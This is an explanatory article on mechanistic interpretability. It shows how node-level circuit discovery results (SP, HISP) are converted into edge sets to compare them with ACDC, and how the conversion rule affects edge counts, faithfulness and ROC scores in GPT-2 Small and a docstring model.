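# Converting node-level circuits into edge-level circuits to compare circuit discovery methods

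## Circuits as sets of components and as sets of connections

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to find out which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a behaviour, and how. Much of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers typically choose one narrow task, such as completing a sentence about a war with an end year later than its start year. They then look for a *circuit*, a small portion of the model that performs the task more or less on its own. At first they searched by hand. Since 2023, algorithms have done part of the search, an approach called circuit discovery.

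Some of these algorithms return a list of model components, and others return a list of connections between components. Comparing their performance requires a common format, so researchers usually convert the component list into a connection list, most often by keeping every connection between two listed components. This conversion affects the resulting circuit's size and score, and therefore how much one can conclude from a published comparison.

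### How a transformer becomes a graph

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 Small, the model used in most experiments on this subject, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from one token position to another. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

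For every token the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. It starts as an embedding of the token. Each component takes the current vector as its input and adds its own output to it, so later components add to what earlier ones wrote and never overwrite it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the consequence as an equation. If $y_0$ is the embedding and $y_j$ the output of layer $j$ (they count attention and MLPs as separate layers), then layer $i$ computes

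$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big).$$

The input to a late component is thus a sum with one term for each earlier component. For example, the MLP in the eleventh layer receives the output of a head in the third layer directly, as one of the terms, despite the layers between them. In this sense, every component "reads from" every earlier one. The hardware running the model stores only the running total and doesn't compute these connections one by one, but a researcher can write out the total term by term and then change a single term. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorized view of the transformer.

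In the resulting graph, a *node* is a component treated as one unit, usually an attention head or an MLP but sometimes a single neuron. An *edge* carries one node's output into a later node's input through the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines it as a set of nodes and edges.

A list of edges shows how a circuit's components are connected, which a list of nodes does not. Suppose a circuit contains head A in an early layer and head B in a late one. A might feed into B, with only B writing to the output, or both might write to the output with no connection between them. The node list is the same in both cases, but the edge lists differ, and a reader would infer a different algorithm from each.

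### Counting the edges

Attention heads complicate the edge count because each head uses its input in three ways, to compute a query, a key and a value at each position. The head weights other positions by how well their keys match the query at a given position, then outputs the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. Queries, keys and values come from separate matrices, so a researcher can change the input to the query without changing the input to the key. Researchers therefore commonly draw three edges from each earlier node to a later head.

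*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. The breakdown below is a reconstruction from the architecture and gives the same total. A head in layer $l$ (counting from 0) can read from the embedding and from the thirteen nodes of each earlier layer, so it has $1 + 13l$ sources. An MLP can also read from the twelve heads of its own layer.

| Where the edges end | Calculation | Edges |
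|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values of heads | 12 heads × 3 inputs × 870 sources, summed over layers | 31,320 |
| MLPs | sum of 13 + 13*l* over twelve layers | 1,014 |
| Final output | 1 embedding + 144 heads + 12 MLPs | 157 |
| All edges through the residual stream | | 32,491 |
| Internal edges | 144 heads × 3 | 432 |
| Total with internal edges | | 32,923 |

The last two rows account for a second edge total in the literature. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ACDC algorithm, reports 32,923 edges for the same model's graph. The extra 432 edges are exactly three per head. Bhaskar and colleagues, who follow the same convention, describe each head as four linked nodes (a query, a key, a value and an output). The links inside the head, called *internal edges*, do not pass through the residual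 stream and do not show which components are connected to each other.

It is an inference that the surplus comes from internal edges, but adding internal edges to residual edges also reproduces the other totals in the ACDC paper. A two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs has 257 residual edges and 48 internal edges, which add up to the 305 that Conmy and colleagues report. A four-layer model of the same design has 1,281 residual edges and 96 internal edges, which add up to the 1,377 they report.

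AutoCircuit, Miller and colleagues' software library, leaves out internal edges. This changes the edge count of the full GPT-2 Small model by only 1.3%, but it could matter more for a circuit of a few dozen edges, where each head may add up to three internal edges.

Other choices change the total much more. Merging each head's three inputs into one would cut the residual edges of GPT-2 Small to 11,611 (the same arithmetic without the factor of three). *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports 2,041 edges for its complete head-level graph of the model, so that graph must merge or omit connections included in the count above. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every node a separate copy at each token position, which raises the total for GPT-2 Small to an average of about 593,000 edges on one set of prompts. That number depends on prompt length. A claim that a circuit contains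 "1% of the edges" therefore means little unless the reader knows which graph the percentage refers to.

### Ablation and faithfulness

To test whether a part of the model matters, researchers *ablate* it by replacing its activation, the vector it outputs on a given prompt, with a value that should carry no information about the task. *Zero ablation* uses a vector of zeros. *Mean ablation* uses the average activation over some dataset. *Resample ablation* uses the same component's activation on a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original but calls for a different answer. Miller and colleagues note that zeros can push the model far outside its normal range of activations. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to that range and delete only the information that varies between prompts.

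Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge that leaves the node changes what only one of those components receives. Ablating every edge that leaves a node has the same effect as ablating the node.

*Faithfulness* is how closely the model reproduces its full behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna and colleagues give an exact version for edges. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if not. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Then every node $v$ receives as its input

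$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \big).$$

This is an ordinary run on the clean prompt if the circuit contains every edge, and a run on the corrupted prompt if it contains none. The value $z_u$ may differ from $u$'s output in an ordinary run because $u$'s inputs may be partly corrupted. If none of a node's incoming edges are in the circuit, the node outputs its corrupted value, so its outgoing edges contribute nothing even if the circuit includes them. Hanna and colleagues prune such nodes before evaluating a circuit.

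The last step is to compare the circuit's output with the full model's. One common measure is the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Another is a task score, such as the difference in logits (the model's raw scores for tokens) between the right answer and a wrong one. To make task scores comparable, Hanna and colleagues rescale them as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means the circuit's score matches the full model's on clean prompts.

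### ROC curves over edges

Faithfulness needs no prior knowledge of the right answer. Conmy and colleagues also wanted to know whether an algorithm finds the circuit that human researchers had found before, and for this they treated circuit discovery as a classification problem. Some earlier study supplies a *reference circuit*, the set of edges $E^*$ that counts as correct. The algorithm returns a set $E$, and every edge in the full graph $G$ is either in it or not. Two rates describe the result:

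$$\text{TPR} = \frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E^*|}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{|E \setminus E^*|}{|G \setminus E^*|}.$$

The true-positive rate is the share of correct edges that the algorithm found, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect edges that it included. Every algorithm has a setting that controls the size of its circuits, and each value tested gives one point on a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) joins these points, and the *AUC* is the area under it. An AUC of 1 means the algorithm can find every correct edge before it includes an incorrect one, and picking edges at random gives about 0.5. Conmy and colleagues used only the best points for each algorithm and joined them pessimistically, in steps that assume no improvement between one point and the next.

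The true-positive and false-positive rates have very different denominators. For indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must name the person who receives something, Conmy and colleagues use a reference circuit of 1,041 edges. Nearly 32,000 edges lie outside that circuit, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about 320 wrong edges, close to a third of the number in the circuit itself.

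### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

ACDC stands for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts from the complete graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last, and call the current subgraph $H$. At the start $H$ is the whole graph $G$.
2. At each node $v$, go through the earlier nodes $w$ that feed into it. Remove the edge from $w$ to $v$ provisionally by substituting the corrupted activation, which gives $H_{\text{new}}$.
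3. Compute how much worse the output has become, $D_{KL}(G \| H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \| H)$. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Continue until every node has had its turn, and return $H$.

A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. On IOI, $\tau = 0.00398$ left 443 of the 32,923 edges. The order of the tests can change the outcome because each test compares against a graph from which earlier tests have removed edges. Conmy and colleagues normally went from higher- to lower-numbered heads within a layer, but in one experiment they found that the opposite order was important for better results.

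ACDC is slow because it needs at least one run of the model per edge. Bhaskar and colleagues timed it at 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours, for 200 examples of IOI on GPT-2 Small. They consider it prohibitive for CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges.

### Subnetwork Probing: learning a mask over nodes

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) developed Subnetwork Probing (SP) in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* to find out what linguistic knowledge a pretrained model already contains. The standard technique trains a small classifier on the model's activations, which leaves some doubt about whether the classifier learned the task itself. SP instead searches for a part of the model that does the task when the rest of the weights are set to zero.

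The search learns a mask. Each weight, or each group of weights, gets a mask value $Z_i$ between 0 and 1. A choice between keeping and dropping has no gradient, so Cao and colleagues made the mask random and smooth during training. They draw $U_i$ uniformly from $[0,1]$ and compute

$$S_i = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\tfrac{U_i}{1-U_i} + \theta_i\Big)\right), \qquad Z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,S_i - 0.1)\big).$$

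Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a fixed temperature, and $\theta_i$ is the learned parameter. The second formula stretches $S_i$ slightly beyond the interval from 0 to 1 and clips it, so that mask values can be exactly 0 or 1. Training minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the average probability that a mask value is nonzero, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser mask.

Cao and colleagues masked at several levels, from single weights through neurons to whole layers. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies the same technique to weights and uses a threshold at the end to set every mask value to 0 or 1.

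Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn SP into a circuit discovery method. They dropped the classifier. (They describe it as something that Cao and colleagues trained after the mask, although the 2021 paper trains the two together.) They replaced the task loss with the objective that ACDC uses, normally the KL divergence from the full model. And they masked activations instead of weights, so that a component $C$ outputs

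$$Z_C\, C(x) + (1 - Z_C)\, C(x')$$

on a clean prompt $x$ with corrupted partner $x'$. A mask value of 0 now means resample ablation, where in the original it meant zero. After training they rounded each mask value to 0 or 1. The result is one *node mask*, a decision to keep or drop each node. To get a range of circuit sizes they repeated the training with values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 250.

### HISP: ranking nodes by a gradient

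The Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) is older still. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, asked how many attention heads a trained model can lose. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is absent, and measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right|.$$

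$\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output, and the second form follows from the first by the chain rule. The absolute value keeps positive and negative effects on different examples from cancelling. Michel and colleagues normalised the scores within each layer and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model, and 40% in the language model BERT, without a noticeable loss of performance.

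For circuit discovery Conmy and colleagues replaced the loss with a metric $F$ and let $\xi$ interpolate between the clean and the corrupted activation, just as the mask does in their version of SP. Differentiating with respect to $\xi$ then gives the difference between the two activations where the original formula had the activation itself:

$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \big(C(x_i) - C(x'_i)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)} \right|.$$

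In addition to head outputs, they scored the query, key and value of every head and the output of every MLP. The $k$ components with the highest scores form a circuit, and varying $k$ gives the whole ROC curve from a single set of scores.

HISP takes little compute because the scores for all nodes come from the same few passes through the model. However, each score is a linear estimate at one point. If the loss is flat around the clean activation, the estimate is close to zero even when swapping in the corrupted activation would change the output a great deal. Hanna and colleagues describe this problem for edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies nearly the same formula to edges.

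### Two kinds of output, one scale

Conmy and colleagues' changes let all three methods use the same corrupted prompts and the same metric, but the methods' outputs still differ in form. ACDC keeps or removes each edge separately, while SP and HISP keep or remove nodes and do not identify which of the remaining nodes communicate.

In GPT-2 Small, HISP as adapted ranks only 444 items (three for each of 144 heads, plus twelve MLPs), so moving the cut-off can produce at most 445 different circuits, each containing the one before. In an edge-level ROC curve, however, each of those circuits is scored on whether it correctly includes or excludes each of about 32,900 edges.

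This problem also arises with methods newer than those from 2019 and 2021. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) also learns masks over nodes, now down to single neurons, with 55,465 trainable parameters for GPT-2 Small, and compares its method with edge-based ones such as EAP.

One solution is to compare circuits by their nodes instead of their edges. Conmy and colleagues did this in an appendix and called it fairer to SP and HISP, though less suited to ACDC. Another is to rewrite SP and HISP to mask or score edges, as Miller and colleagues did a year later. In their main comparison in 2023, however, Conmy and colleagues kept SP and HISP as node methods and compared edges, counting every edge between two unmasked nodes as part of the circuit.

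## The conversion rules and what follows from them by argument

One way to turn a node mask into an edge set is to count every edge between two unmasked nodes, but there are other rules, and some published code uses one of them. Many of the effects of this choice can be worked out from the structure of the graph, without running a model. The usual rules all give the same model output on every prompt, but their edge counts and ROC scores can be very different.

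### The rules in set notation

Let $G$ be the set of all edges, as before, and let $S$ be the set of nodes that a mask keeps. $S$ always contains the embedding and the final output, because the methods do not mask these. The *induced-subgraph rule* keeps an edge if the mask keeps both of its ends:

$$E_{\text{ind}}(S) = \{(u,v) \in G : u \in S \text{ and } v \in S\}.$$

This is the rule that Conmy and colleagues give for SP and HISP. The *outgoing-edge rule* ignores the destination:

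$$E_{\text{out}}(S) = \{(u,v) \in G : u \in S\}.$$

Every edge in $E_{\text{ind}}(S)$ is also in $E_{\text{out}}(S)$. The extra edges in the second set run from kept nodes to dropped ones.

Some masks, such as those from the adapted form of HISP, treat a head's query, key and value separately. An edge into a head's query is then kept only if both its source and that query are in $S$. This doesn't determine when the head's output is kept, so for the counts below we assume it is kept if the mask keeps at least one of the head's three inputs.

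Researchers sometimes clean up the circuit by removing every edge that lies on no path from the embedding to the output. Conmy and colleagues did part of this for the IOI circuit they display, removing edges that no path from the input reaches.

In a transformer's graph, the two rules give the same edges after the full clean-up. On any path from the embedding to the output that uses only edges in $E_{\text{out}}(S)$, every node except the last is the source of one of these edges, so it is in $S$. The last node is the output, which is also in $S$, so all edges on the path belong to $E_{\text{ind}}(S)$. The clean-up removes nothing from $E_{\text{ind}}(S)$, because each kept node has a direct edge from the embedding and another to the output, which puts any edge from $u$ to $v$ on the path embedding → $u$ → $v$ → output. The two rules therefore differ only when edges are counted before the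 clean-up.

The reverse conversion, *edge-to-node projection*, keeps each node that touches a kept edge:

$$N(E) = \{v : v \text{ is an end of some edge in } E\}.$$

Comparing circuits by their nodes requires converting ACDC's edges to nodes. Converting nodes to edges by the induced-subgraph rule and then back returns the original nodes, since $N(E_{\text{ind}}(S)) = S$. Converting edges to nodes and then back returns every original edge and usually adds others. A node-level comparison therefore uses the whole output of SP or HISP but discards ACDC's information about which kept nodes are connected to each other.

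Projection is useless on an outgoing-edge set that has not been cleaned up. The embedding is always in $S$ and has an edge to every other node, so every node touches a kept edge and projection returns all of them.

### Why the model's output stays the same

Ablating a set of nodes gives the same final model output as ablating all the edges that a conversion rule leaves out. This holds under either rule, as long as the mask is binary and acts on what nodes write to the residual stream.

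To see this, let $m_u$ be 1 if the mask keeps node $u$ and 0 if not. Let $f_u$ be the function that node $u$ computes, and $a_u$ the value that replaces its output under ablation (a corrupted activation, a mean or zero). With node ablation, node $v$ receives

$$x_v = \sum_u \big( m_u f_u(x_u) + (1-m_u)\, a_u \big),$$

where the sum runs over the nodes that feed $v$. With edge ablation, the earlier formula for faithfulness applies, with $a_u$ as the replacement value:

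$$\tilde{x}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv} f_u(\tilde{x}_u) + (1-i_{uv})\, a_u \big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the converted circuit. The embedding is the same in both cases.

Under the outgoing-edge rule, $i_{uv} = m_u$, so the two formulas are the same. If we go through the nodes from input to output, we find that each node receives the same input in both experiments, and so does the final output.

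Under the induced-subgraph rule, $i_{uv} = m_u m_v$. If the mask keeps $v$, this again equals $m_u$. The input to $v$ then depends only on the outputs of earlier kept nodes and on fixed ablation values, so the same induction works for all kept nodes. A dropped node $v$ may receive different inputs in the two experiments, but this doesn't affect later nodes. No edge leaving $v$ is in the circuit, so every later node receives $a_v$ from it in both experiments. The final output is a kept node, so it receives the same input in both experiments.

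The extra edges that the outgoing-edge rule adds therefore change only the inputs of nodes whose outputs the researcher has already replaced. They make the circuit larger but cannot change its faithfulness.

The blog post *How to do patching fast* describes an implementation that illustrates this. Changing one edge shifts the destination's input by exactly the change in the source's output, so the code gives each destination a list of mask values, one per incoming edge, and adds up the shifts. Under the outgoing-edge rule, every destination gets the same list, which is the node mask.

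The AutoCircuit library uses the rule for this purpose. Its documentation page *Docstring official* covers a circuit that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found by hand in 2023 in a small model that completes Python docstrings. They specified individual edges but measured overall performance by patching whole heads. The library includes an outgoing-edge version of the circuit so that users can replicate that measurement with edge-level code.

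Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness of published circuits changes when they ablate edges instead of nodes. This does not conflict with the proof, because their edge experiments kept only the edges that the original researchers had named, which leave out many connections between kept heads.

### Where the equality fails

The proof holds only for binary masks. During training, SP's mask values lie between 0 and 1, so $m_u m_v$ is generally smaller than $m_u$ even when both nodes are partly kept. The final rounding makes the values binary, so the proof then applies.

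A second problem arises when the mask acts on queries, keys or values, because these don't go into the residual stream. Suppose a mask drops the query of one head and keeps its key and value. Node ablation replaces the query vector. The induced-subgraph rule instead ablates every edge into the query, which replaces the *input* from which the head computes it. Whether the two agree depends on the ablation value:

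- With resample ablation they agree. The corrupted outputs of all earlier nodes add up to the residual stream of the corrupted run, and from that the head computes exactly its corrupted query.
- With zero ablation they generally differ. Node ablation sets the query to zero. Edge ablation sets its input to zero, and the bias terms in the computation can still produce a nonzero query.
- With mean ablation they also generally differ. Transformers rescale each component's input by a nonlinear step called layer normalisation, so the query computed from an average input is not the average of the queries.

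This matters for published experiments because Conmy and colleagues also ran their comparison with zero ablation. Zeroing a query and zeroing the edges that enter it can give different KL divergences, even if both experiments start from the same node mask.

With such masks, the outgoing-edge rule also keeps the edges from kept nodes into a dropped query. Disabling the query then requires cutting the internal edge that links it to the rest of its head. If a library's graph leaves out internal edges, the converted circuit would contain a working query that the mask had dropped, and the outputs could differ even with resample ablation.

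The clean-up step also depends on the ablation value. Removing an edge with no path to the output is always safe. If an edge's source has no path from the embedding, resample ablation makes that source output its corrupted value anyway, so removing the edge changes nothing. This is why Conmy and colleagues call their clean-up equivalent in computation. With zero ablation, the source receives zeros but may still output something nonzero, and removing its outgoing edges would then change the result. This can happen to a circuit that ACDC finds edge by edge, but not to one converted by the induced-subgraph rule from a mask on whole nodes, since every kept node there reads from the embedding.

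### One set of heads, two edge counts

The docstring circuit is small enough to work out by hand. The four-layer model's graph has 1,377 edges, including internal edges. Given a Python function definition with a partly written docstring, the model must predict the next variable name after ":param".

Conmy and colleagues say the hand-found circuit has eight main heads but list only seven. The missing one is 1.2 (layer 1, head 2, counting from 0), which they discuss later in the same passage as one of the manual heads that ACDC did not find. *Docstring official* also includes it. The full set is 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6.

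The table shows the number of edges that each rule assigns to these heads. For example, a head in layer 0 can write to the queries, keys and values of 24 later heads and to the output, which makes 73 edges. Only five of those later heads are in the set, so the induced-subgraph rule keeps 16 of the 73.

| Source of the edges | Outgoing-edge rule | Induced-subgraph rule |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 97 | 25 |
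| 3 heads in layer 0 | 3 × 73 = 219 | 3 × 16 = 48 |
| 2 heads in layer 1 | 2 × 49 = 98 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| 1 head in layer 2 | 25 | 7 |
| 2 heads in layer 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Internal edges of the 8 heads | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 465 | 126 |

Conmy and colleagues report 464 edges for the version of the manual circuit that contains all connections between the given heads. That description fits the induced-subgraph rule, which gives 126 edges, but 464 is one fewer than the outgoing-edge rule gives. This suggests that they used the outgoing-edge rule, though they do not explain the missing edge. One guess is that they left out the direct connection from the embedding to the output. The count also supports the list of eight heads, because the outgoing-edge rule would give 413 edges if head 1.2 were left out.

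If the inference is right, the paper counts edges by the induced-subgraph rule for SP and HISP, and by the outgoing-edge rule for the manual heads. This affects two of its comparisons. In the first, ACDC found a circuit of 258 edges that scored better than the eight manual heads on both of the paper's metrics. Conmy and colleagues also call this circuit more specific, because it has fewer edges than the 464 they count for the heads. Under the induced-subgraph rule, the heads have 126 edges, and ACDC's circuit is about twice as large. In the second, a different ACDC run found a better-scoring circuit of 98 edges, which they describe as having 79% fewer edges than the head-based circuit. Against 126 edges, the reduction is 22%, so ACDC still does better, but by a much smaller margin. The manual heads' scores would be the same under either rule, because the model's output does not change.

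AutoCircuit's version is even larger. Its function adds heads 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3, which improve the circuit's performance. By the same arithmetic, it returns 588 of the 1,281 residual edges, or 46% of the graph, whereas the induced-subgraph rule would return 177.

The rules differ most, in relative terms, for small circuits. If a mask keeps a random share $p$ of the nodes, the outgoing-edge rule keeps an edge between two nodes with probability $p$, and the induced-subgraph rule keeps it with probability about $p^2$. Keeping 10% of the nodes gives roughly 10% of the edges under the outgoing-edge rule and 1% under the induced-subgraph rule, apart from the edges that touch the embedding or the output.

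The outgoing-edge rule also adds more edges for early nodes than for late ones. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing residual edges and a head in the last layer has two. Two masks that each keep ten heads can therefore differ by thousands of edges in reported size only because their heads are in different layers. Under the induced-subgraph rule, the size depends on how many other kept nodes each head can connect to, and it varies much less.

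### Edge scores from node scores

Converting HISP's node ranking at every threshold amounts to giving each edge a score of its own. Write $s(v)$ for the score of node $v$, and let $S_t$ contain the nodes with $s(v) \ge t$. The induced-subgraph rule includes the edge from $u$ to $v$ exactly when $s(u) \ge t$ and $s(v) \ge t$, which is the same condition as

$$\min\big(s(u), s(v)\big) \ge t.$$

The induced-subgraph rule keeps an edge $u \to v$ at threshold $t$ when both $s(u) \ge t$ and $s(v) \ge t$, so each edge gets the lower of its two nodes' scores. The outgoing-edge rule requires only $s(u) \ge t$, so each edge gets its source's score. The embedding and the final output count as having infinite scores, so an edge from the embedding gets its destination's score under the induced-subgraph rule, and an edge into the output gets its source's score under either rule.

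Neither formula contains any information about the edge itself, and this limits the orderings that a node ranking can produce. Take three nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$, from early to late, and suppose that the true circuit is the chain $a \to b \to c$, without the shortcut $a \to c$. A good edge ranking would put both links of the chain above the shortcut. No set of node scores can do this under the induced-subgraph rule:

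- If $b$ has the lowest score, both links get that score, and the shortcut gets an equal or higher one.
- If $a$ has the lowest score, the shortcut ties with $a \to b$.
- If $c$ has the lowest score, the shortcut ties with $b \to c$.

Under the outgoing-edge rule, $a \to b$ and $a \to c$ always tie.

Miller and colleagues make this criticism of the 2023 comparison in a footnote. They point out that two nodes can each be important while the edge between them is not, so SP and HISP may be unable to order the edges correctly. Their experiments use the edge-native versions.

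The footnote applies to SP in a slightly different form, because SP doesn't produce one ranking. Conmy and colleagues trained a new mask for each value of $\lambda$, and the resulting node sets need not be nested. But any single mask that yields both links of the chain has kept all three nodes, so it also yields the shortcut.

Heads 1.2 and 2.0 in the docstring circuit are such a pair. Both are in the reference circuit and write to the keys of the two last-layer heads, but the reference contains none of the three edges from 1.2 to 2.0. Converting any node mask that keeps both heads, along with the query, key and value of 2.0, adds all three edges.

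For gradient-based scores one can say more exactly what gets lost. Consider an MLP or any other node $u$ that writes to the residual stream. Its output $z_u$ is one term in the input $x_v$ of every later node $v$, so the chain rule gives

$$(z_u - z'_u)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_u} = \sum_v (z_u - z'_u)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_v}.$$

The left side is HISP's score for one prompt, before it takes the absolute value. Each term on the right is, up to sign, the score that edge attribution patching gives to the edge from $u$ to $v$. HISP's node score on a prompt is thus the absolute value of a sum of edge scores. One strong edge and thirty useless ones can give the same total as thirty-one weak edges, and the conversion then distinguishes the edges leaving the node only by the score of the node at the other end. Edges with opposite effects can also cancel. A node with two outgoing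 edges, scored +5 and −5, would score zero, and HISP would drop it although both edges matter.

### The ROC score of a perfect node mask

Suppose that a node-level method makes no mistakes at all, and keeps exactly the nodes of the reference circuit $E^*$, so that $S = N(E^*)$. Every reference edge has both ends in $S$, and the true-positive rate is 1. The false-positive rate under the induced-subgraph rule is

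$$\text{FPR} = \frac{|E_{\text{ind}}(S)| - |E^*|}{|G| - |E^*|}.$$

Unless the reference circuit contains every possible edge between its nodes, the converted circuit contains false edges that the method could not exclude. The converted circuit's precision, the share of its edges that are correct, equals the density of the reference circuit, $|E^*| / |E_{\text{ind}}(S)|$.

The reference for the docstring task has 37 edges according to the figure and table in Conmy and colleagues' paper, although one passage gives 39. *Docstring official* lists 24 edges, all through the residual stream, and attributes the exact set to Heimersheim. These edges end at 13 different queries, keys and values, and adding one internal edge for each gives 37, matching the figure and table. The 24 edges involve only six of the eight heads. Conmy and colleagues say that the other two, 0.2 and 0.4, are not relevant on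 these prompts. All 37 edges start and end within the set of eight, so both conversion rules include them all.

| Nodes kept | Rule | Edges | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight manual heads | Outgoing-edge | 465 | 8.0% | 31.9% |
| Eight manual heads | Induced-subgraph | 126 | 29.4% | 6.6% |
| Six reference heads | Outgoing-edge | 313 | 11.8% | 20.6% |
| Six reference heads | Induced-subgraph | 82 | 45.1% | 3.4% |
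| Six reference heads, only their 13 reference inputs | Induced-subgraph | 69 | 53.6% | 2.4% |

The reported 464 edges give the same rounded figures as 465. The eight manual heads produce 89 false edges under the induced-subgraph rule, 44 of which come from the two superfluous heads. The other 45 come from the conversion itself and would remain even if the heads were exactly right.

Masking queries, keys and values separately helps only a little. A perfect mask at that level still adds 32 false edges, because it determines which of a head's inputs are kept but not which sources feed each input. Most of the 32 are in the last layer. Five kept nodes can feed each of the three inputs of heads 3.0 and 3.6, which makes 30 edges, but only ten of these are in the reference, so the other 20 are false.

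A node-level method can remove false edges only by dropping a node, which also removes correct edges. For example, dropping head 1.2 from the perfect mask would remove eight false edges and eight correct ones.

Under the induced-subgraph rule, the false edges added by conversion affect the AUC less than the precision figures suggest. The false-positive rate divides by the 1,340 edges outside the reference circuit, so 45 false edges amount to only 3.4%. If a method returns exactly the right heads at one of its settings, its curve reaches a true-positive rate of 1 at a false-positive rate of 0.034, and its AUC is at least 1 − 0.034 = 0.966. With separate queries, keys and values, the lower bound is 0.976. A lower AUC on this task means that the method did not return exactly the right nodes at any tested setting. The conversion therefore explains only a small part of a poor score, though for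 a method that comes close to the right nodes, it may explain most of the gap between its AUC and 1.

The same reasoning gives rough false-positive rates for larger models. If the 1,041-edge reference for IOI had a density of one half, a perfect node mask would add another 1,041 edges, for a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. The rate would rise to about 13% at a density of one fifth.

All these figures assume the reference is correct, but the docstring reference may not be. According to Conmy and colleagues, Heimersheim and Janiak speculated that these were the most important edges and lacked the software to test them. Some of the edges counted as false may therefore contribute to the model's computation.

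### Edges that enter in blocks

Node-level methods also lose area between the points of the ROC curve. Each time HISP's threshold admits another node, all of that node's edges to previously kept nodes enter the circuit together, so the curve has no points for circuits with only some of those edges.

Pessimistic interpolation gives no credit for the gap. Suppose a block raises the false-positive rate by $\Delta f$ and the true-positive rate by $\Delta t$. Compared with a straight line between the two points, the step loses a triangle of area

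$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta f\, \Delta t.$$

Adding the block's edges one at a time in random order should give roughly a straight line. If a method splits the block into $k$ equal parts with the same mix of correct and false edges, it loses $k$ triangles, each with $1/k^2$ of the original area. The total loss falls by a factor of $k$, even though the split adds no information about which edges are correct. An edge-level method can therefore score higher than a node-level one simply because it adds edges in smaller groups.

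In the docstring example, a method that returns the perfect 69-edge circuit at one setting and nothing useful at any smaller size would get an AUC of 0.976 under pessimistic interpolation. Adding the same 69 edges one by one in random order would give about 0.988. So half of the missing area comes from the size of the 69-edge block, and the rest comes from the false edges in it.

The effect is larger under the outgoing-edge rule, because the embedding is always in $S$. A mask that drops every head still yields all 97 edges that leave the embedding. Eight of them are in the reference and 89 are not, so the false-positive rate is already 6.6%. Every other mask includes these 97 edges too, so the pessimistic curve stays at zero up to that rate, and no node-level method could score above 0.934 on this task.

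Block size depends on both the method and how densely a researcher samples its settings. HISP can use every cut-off. SP has only one point per trained mask, and Conmy and colleagues list 32 values of $\lambda$ for their induction experiment. ACDC needs a new run for each threshold, so its curve also has gaps and loses area in them in the same way. More runs can narrow ACDC's gaps down to single edges, whereas a node-level method must add at least one whole node at a time.

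## Scores against circuits that researchers found by hand

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC, SP and HISP with hand-found circuits for three language-model tasks. They computed each AUC twice, once over edges and once over nodes, which gives a rough test of how much the conversion hurt the node-level methods, SP and HISP. If it hurt them badly, they should catch up with ACDC in the node-level scores. In the main comparison, the gap between SP and ACDC hardly changes, while HISP catches up on one task and falls further behind on the other two.

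### The 2023 comparison

For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from one template, in which John and Mary go to the store and the text ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The corrupted versions mention three different names, so neither of the first two is the obvious answer. For Greater-Than, they used 100 prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small has to complete with a number above 17. The corrupted versions start in a year ending in 01, so almost any number is a correct completion. For Docstring, the corrupted prompts have random variable names in both the function definition and the docstring.

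The main comparison uses resample ablation, with KL divergence as the objective. The induced-subgraph rule converts the node sets from SP and HISP into edges.

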